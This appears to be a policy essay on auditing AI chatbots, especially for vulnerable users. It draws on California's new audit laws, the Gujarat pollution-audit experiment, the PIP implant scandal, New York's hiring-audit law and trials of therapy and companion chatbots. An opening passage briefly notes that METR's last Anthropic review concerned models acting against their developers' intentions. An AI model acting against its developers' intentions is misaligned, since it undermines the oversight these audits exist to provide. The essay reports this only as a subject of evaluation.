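Transluce says that this isn't "employee-like" access. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

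The audits announced at Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover harm to vulnerable users. METR's work at Anthropic concerns the risks of building very capable models, and its last review was about models acting against their developers' intentions. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Transluce will come closest, because it will review OpenAI's tests for manipulation, but the transcripts it has arranged to see come from training and test runs, not customer conversations.

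The same arrangement could work for those conversations. A company could give a psychiatrist a desk, a secure laptop and the right to publish, and let them read a sample of conversations from adults who had consented. A right to report refused requests, like Transluce's, would be particularly useful because readers would learn if the company had withheld the logs.

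## Can an auditor paid by the company be independent?

An auditor who has seen the conversation logs must still be willing to report what is in them. Under Adam's Law, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whom to hire two years later. An auditor known for finding problems may lose that work to one who finds fewer. This can weaken an audit even without bribery, because a firm can simply spend less time looking for problems.

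An unpaid auditor still depends on the company when the audit is voluntary. Transluce is working at OpenAI for free, but it needs OpenAI's consent to come back. Readers can easily see the conflict of interest when app makers study their own products, but they may trust an outside firm's report more than they should because it looks independent.

### The factories of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories that could pollute heavily had to hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The safeguards were good on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report.

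Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit results unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

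The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system, and for the other they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
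- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system. The percentages below follow from the paper's estimates for all pollutants together.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
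| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty only when the violation was large. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was under 50%.

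The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised its average. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11. The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the new system had no comparison group without it. Two years may also be too short to see whether the rechecking engineers would eventually collude with the auditors.

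### Copying the experiment for chatbots

California could fairly easily assign auditors and pool their fees. Each company above the revenue threshold would pay into a fund, and the state would draw an auditor for it from the state registry. Auditors need time to learn a company's systems, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work. A four-year assignment would cover two child safety audits.

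The pool of auditors may be small. In New York City, three firms wrote over half of the published audits of hiring algorithms, according to AI Audits USA. If the pool is small, a random draw would often pick the firm the company would have chosen anyway, but that firm would no longer need to please the company to get the work.

Rechecks should be easier for chatbots than for factories, because a second team could rerun the same test conversations from its own office or rescore the same sample of logs. The company would have to keep the audited version available, since a chatbot can change even in the ten days that typically passed before a recheck in Gujarat. Rechecking one audit in five would be too little. If ten companies each need an audit every two years, only one audit a year would be rechecked, so it would be better to recheck a fifth of the findings in every audit.

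The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy because psychiatrists may disagree about a reply to a suicidal user, as those in Jafari and colleagues' study often did, whereas engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney. If auditors earned more for matching a second opinion, they would learn to guess that opinion. A bonus could still work for plain facts, such as whether the one-hour limit takes effect or a helpline number appears.

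Honest reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. If California's attorney general never asks for the full version, a damning report could have as little effect as a reading slightly over the limit did in Gujarat.

### The implants that nobody tested

Roughly 300,000 women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. To sell them in Europe, PIP needed certification from a notified body, the same kind of private organisation that reviews higher-risk therapy apps there. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

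TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

The fee may not have been the main problem. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it, and PIP could have deceived an auditor paid by the state just as easily if that auditor had announced its visits and read only what it was given. EU law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years. An auditor under Adam's Law could be deceived in the same way if it relied on the company's documents. Instead, it could talk to the chatbot through ordinary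 accounts without warning, much as a device auditor would test an implant, and check server records to see which version users were getting, much as a device auditor would check invoices.

The women also had trouble holding the auditor responsible. The Court of Justice ruled that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. German courts rejected the patient's claim. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in another case, but not until 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

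### Hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. The city has enforced it since July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

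The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers the tools they use. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller looked at 32 companies that New York City's consumer agency had checked under the city's AI hiring law. The agency had found one possible violation, and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

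A company could decide it didn't need an auditor, and the city rarely checked, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the auditors were honest. Gujarat had a similar problem. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it, and the researchers suspect that some of these plants were especially dirty.

Adam's Law leaves chatbot companies similar discretion, but the attorney general could publish a list of companies that should be filing, so a missing audit would be easy to notice.

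### Whether reputation is enough

Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and investors still rely on the audits. Defenders of the arrangement argue that an audit firm's business depends mainly on its reputation. If it approves false accounts for one client, it may lose all the others, and its accountants may lose their licences.

Some evidence suggests that auditors paid by the company can be independent. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress and found no sign that auditors who earned more in consulting fees from a client were less willing to warn that it might fail. Even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have charged somewhat more.

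But an auditor's concern for its reputation did not protect Enron's investors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and Andersen soon lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies, which is about the worst penalty an audit firm can face. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

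After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect audit firms. For 2024, the board reported that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the overall rate is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were false. But these failures occurred even though the auditors were licensed professionals who knew that an inspector might check their work.

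Concern for reputation is likely to restrain chatbot auditors less than it restrains financial auditors. False accounts often come to light when the company runs out of money, but a careless chatbot audit may never be exposed, because deaths are rare and their causes are disputed. Investors also reward a company for hiring a strict auditor, since they lose money if the accounts are wrong. A chatbot company has much less to gain from a strict auditor unless schools, insurers or courts start asking for one.

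### Comparing California's rules with the remedies

| Remedy | What it would help prevent | California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|
| The state assigns auditors | Shopping for a lenient auditor | No, the company chooses |
| Pooled fees | Using payment to influence the result | No, the company pays the auditor directly |
| Repeat checks | Careless or invented findings | Not required, but registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years |
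| Liability for false reports | Deliberate lies | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general, but no signature under penalty of perjury |
| Publication in full | Hiding bad findings | No, the company publishes its own summary |
| Limits on consulting | Leniency to protect other business | Partly |

California handles consulting best, since AB 1405 bars firms from auditing their own work. But a firm could still sell the company unrelated advice worth ten times the audit fee, unless this would foreseeably compromise its independence. A numerical cap would be clearer. For auditors of banks and listed companies, the EU generally caps fees from a client for other services at 70% of the audit fees.

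The state has done less about false reports. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final text has no such clause. General fraud law may still apply. Tougher liability would deter lies, but it would do less about auditors who don't look very hard and might drive small nonprofit auditors out of the market. The bill does bar auditing firms from punishing employees who report misconduct to the state, according to the text on CalMatters. That protection could be valuable, since people in Gujarat's audit trade knew about the bad audits long before researchers measured them.

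Publishing reports in full would let researchers compare auditors and identify any that never find problems. It could also reveal trade secrets or help users get around safeguards. Sending every full report to the attorney general instead would avoid most of that risk, but the office would need staff with time to read them.

SB 813, the third of California's new acts, comes closer to some of these remedies but is voluntary. From 2028 the state will have criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which can charge the companies they assess but can't accept fees that depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause that makes an audit under the state's standards relevant, but not conclusive, when someone sues over harm from an AI system. This gives companies a reason to get an audit but also makes a lenient audit more valuable. The software trade group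 BSA, which doubted that the state needed such a system yet, fairly complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for these organisations.

The agency that runs the auditor registry can add independence standards by regulation. It could ban all registered auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, and perhaps require them to report when a client dismisses them. The deadline for a chatbot company's summary starts only when the company receives the audit report, so a company that dislikes how an audit is going could dismiss the auditor before there is anything to summarise. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of auditor.

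Assigned auditors and pooled fees would almost certainly need a new statute and more staff. According to the Senate's appropriations committee, the agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405, which mainly created a register and a complaints channel, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Repeat checks could be cheaper to start with. If there were five audits a year, rechecking a fifth of the findings in each would take about as much work as one more audit.

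## Does stricter oversight help or harm people with little other support?

Oversight takes money and time, and a company may respond by dropping its product. If a depressed woman with no therapist relies on that product, losing it could protect her from a dangerous reply or take away the only help she has. She might switch to ChatGPT, which nobody has reviewed as a treatment.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help. Even in rich countries, only 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's developer, says in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around", and he thinks carefully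 tested AI could reach people outside the care system.

Public Citizen asks the FDA to require at least two randomised trials before a therapy chatbot goes on sale, perhaps comparing it with a licensed therapist or with medication (*AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots*, in its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026).

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial tested Therabot and was reported in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

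After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* notes that a fall of five points is clinically meaningful. The Therabot group improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups, about 3.5 points, is a better estimate of the chatbot's effect. Even that estimate may be too high, because the FDA's advisers had good reason to distrust waiting lists as a comparison.

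Only about 27% of the participants were getting other treatment, so the trial reached people with little professional help. But staff read every reply after Therabot sent it, and they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent 260 messages each on average, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages, or once for every four users. If 100,000 people used Therabot in the same way, staff would have 26 million replies to read and about 26,000 interventions to make. If a company sold Therabot without those staff, it would be selling a product the trial didn't test.

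Several later trials were larger or longer, or had tougher comparisons. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested a platform called Kai in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. Kuta and colleagues tested ChatMind, a therapy app, against ChatGPT. In *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, Gallagher (2026) reports on a trial of Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant women and new parents.

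| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with significant symptoms | Waiting list | 4 weeks, with follow-up at 8 | Depression, anxiety and weight concerns improved more with the chatbot |
| Kai | 995 Israeli students in distress | Group therapy; waiting list | 12 weeks, with follow-up 3 months later | Anxiety fell about 2 points more than in either comparison group; depression fell 2 points more than on the waiting list |
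| ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT; no chatbot | 3 weeks | Both chatbots reduced depression on one of two scales, with no clear difference between them |
| Rosie | 400 people who were pregnant or had a young baby | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No difference in anxiety or depression |

Kai seems to have outperformed group therapy led by human therapists on anxiety by 2.17 points, almost the same as its 2.15-point lead over the waiting list. Group therapy therefore had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial, which made it easy to outperform. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial, reports that the gains in anxiety and well-being lasted until the follow-up. Reichman University, where the lead researcher works, says the study was a collaboration with Kai's maker.

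Comparing an AI with human help is more informative when the human help is known to work. There is already good evidence that therapist-supported online courses help with social anxiety, and Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that participants improved almost as much when an AI gave the feedback as when a human did. But in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither an AI nor human peer counsellors did significantly better than no help at all.

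Rosie's failure is also better evidence against giving such chatbots to everyone than against giving them to people who are ill. The typical participant started with an anxiety score of 2 out of 21 and a depression score of 3 out of 27, which left almost no room for improvement.

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review that pooled 20 trials of generative AI. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect that was indistinguishable from zero under a stricter calculation. They had no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months or reported much about safety.

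In *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, Sohn, Ha and colleagues found somewhat larger benefits across 39 trials, especially for people who already had symptoms. But 31 of those trials used chatbots that pick from prepared replies, so the result is weak evidence about products that write their own.

### The people missing from the trials

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa, a chatbot, with patients on a London waiting list for therapy. The researchers invited 625 people, but only 99 agreed to take part. They randomised 76 and lost touch with 30 of them. Depression scores changed by about 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it. A trial this small could easily have missed a benefit. The low uptake is more informative, although the research rather than the app may have put some patients off.

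Trials also tend to exclude the people at greatest risk. Hull and colleagues followed 299 users of Ash for up to a year, excluding anyone with active suicidal thoughts beyond a set level, psychosis or a severe drug or alcohol problem. They found large falls in depression and anxiety by week ten, but the study had no control group, and they classed 57% of participants as following a non-responding pattern.

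The worst reports of harm come from lawsuits about people who were often suicidal or delusional, while the evidence of benefit comes mostly from a different group. Both can be accurate, because a chatbot could modestly help thousands of moderately depressed people and still be disastrous for someone in a manic episode.

### Companion chatbots and heavy use

None of these trials tested a companion app such as Replika, so evidence that therapy apps help with depression can't justify leaving companions alone.

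AI companions may help in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The effect recurred over a week of use, but a week is too short to show whether users stop phoning their friends.

Longer studies are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who chose to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. *The Rise of AI Companions* found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially those who used them heavily and had little human support.

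These findings can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The four-week study assigned people to a type of chatbot or conversation, not to an amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The Rosie trial had the same problem. Its heavier users scored 1.6 points higher on anxiety, but they also slept half an hour longer, and anxious parents probably have more questions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closer to testing cause and effect. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, the researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. People became attached, most of all to a moderately relationship-seeking version, but extended use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. If that holds for isolated people too, limits on companion features would deprive them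 of something they value without making them less healthy.

### When a service closes or changes

Woebot, a therapy chatbot launched in 2017, is the standard example of people losing help because of regulation. Sohn and colleagues' review lists it among the chatbots that use prepared replies. In 2021 the FDA gave its maker a Breakthrough Device designation for a related product for postpartum depression. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the company announced in April 2025 that the app would close on June 30. Users had about two months to download their conversations.

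Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also argued that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (Aguilar, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*). Her account is credible because she knew the company's finances, but it is only one account. No regulator had ordered the app off the market, and Woebot also had to compete with free general-purpose assistants. The closure is decent evidence that FDA approval can be too expensive or difficult for a company that seeks it. Nobody appears to have followed the app's users, so we can't tell from the closure what happened to them.

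Yara AI closed for nearly the opposite reason. Its co-founder, Joe Braidwood, shut the therapy app down after deciding that it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025). In a post quoted in Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), he wrote that for someone in crisis, AI is "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." Founders' explanations can't settle the argument, since these two support different conclusions.

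More evidence on users comes from Replika. In February 2023, around the time of Italy's order against the app, Luka removed its erotic role play feature. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined what users posted on Reddit. Many felt that their companion had become someone else, and they mourned the loss. Luka restored the feature for existing users in March 2023.

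So many people complained of the same thing at once that the update very likely caused the distress. But people who post on Reddit may be unusually attached, and posts can't show how many users became clinically depressed or felt better after a few months. Grief at losing a companion is also poor evidence that the companion was good for the user, though it is a strong reason to give notice of changes, phase them in and direct people to other help.

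Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s could provide a better test. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 with users who had just turned 18, since the two groups are similar in most ways but only the older one kept access. If sleep, self-harm or use of other chatbots differed sharply between them, the ban would probably be the cause, as long as nothing else relevant changed at 18 and the younger users hadn't lied about their age. Without such a comparison, teenagers' complaints and parents' relief can't show whether the ban helped.

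### Who can afford to comply

A small company's costs start well before it applies to a regulator. Therabot took more than 100,000 hours of human work to develop, which would come to more than $3 million at $30 an hour. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA charged about $174,000 to review a De Novo request, or about $43,000 for a small business. Trials, specialist staff and months without revenue usually cost far more than the fee.

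Regulatory delay alone can cause a company to fail. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* describes Kintsugi, a California company whose software analyzed people's voices for signs of depression. The software wasn't a chatbot, but Kintsugi sought De Novo authorization for it, as the maker of a new kind of therapy chatbot might. After long delays, some caused by government shutdowns, Kintsugi ran out of money and released its core technology for anyone to use. The FDA's caution may have been justified, but the technology is now available without the review that Kintsugi had wanted.

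Exempting small companies, as Adam's Law does until 2032, avoids this but leaves many specialist companions without an outside check. A law could instead reduce the requirements for small companies. A company that could never afford an audit could still pay an outsider to run a cheap test such as VERA-MH on its finished product. The test would miss many problems, but it would catch an app that routinely ignores suicidal messages.

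### Where the users go

Closing an app reduces dangerous replies only if few enough of its users move to something worse. If the app mishandles 1% of crisis conversations and the alternative mishandles 3%, closing the app reduces failures only if less than a third of those conversations move. If the alternative is equally safe, closing the app reduces failures if any of its users stop using chatbots altogether. These comparisons leave out the benefits that users lose.

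The ChatMind trial suggests that some people would lose little by switching from a therapy app to ChatGPT, since the two did about equally well over three weeks. Of the people using ChatGPT, 62% completed all their sessions, compared with 39% of those using the therapy app. But the trial was too small to prove that the two are equally good. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and did not show how either would handle psychosis.

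A determined user can also download a free model and run it on a home computer. No company then sees the conversation, so nobody can show a crisis banner, keep the records or hire an auditor. Running a model this way takes some skill and a fairly good computer, which probably limits how many people in distress do it, but there are no reliable figures. Very strict rules on ordinary products would give more people a reason to try.

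### Whether audits reduce harm

No study seems to show that auditing a chatbot has reduced harm to its users. The audits under Adam's Law haven't begun, and the tests of ChatGPT before and after its teen version launched measured its replies, not what happened to teenagers. The closest evidence is still the fall in pollution in Gujarat. The regulator there could cut off a factory's power, which is a much stronger threat than anything in California's audit rules.

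California could test whether stricter oversight helps or harms these people by paying for audits of a randomly chosen group of exempt companion apps. Testers who didn't know which apps had been audited could then compare how audited and unaudited apps responded to the same simulated crises, and willing users of both could answer questions about their health for a year. Deaths would be too rare to compare. The researchers would also need to keep following people whose app closed. Otherwise, an audit that drove users to a more dangerous chatbot would look like a success.
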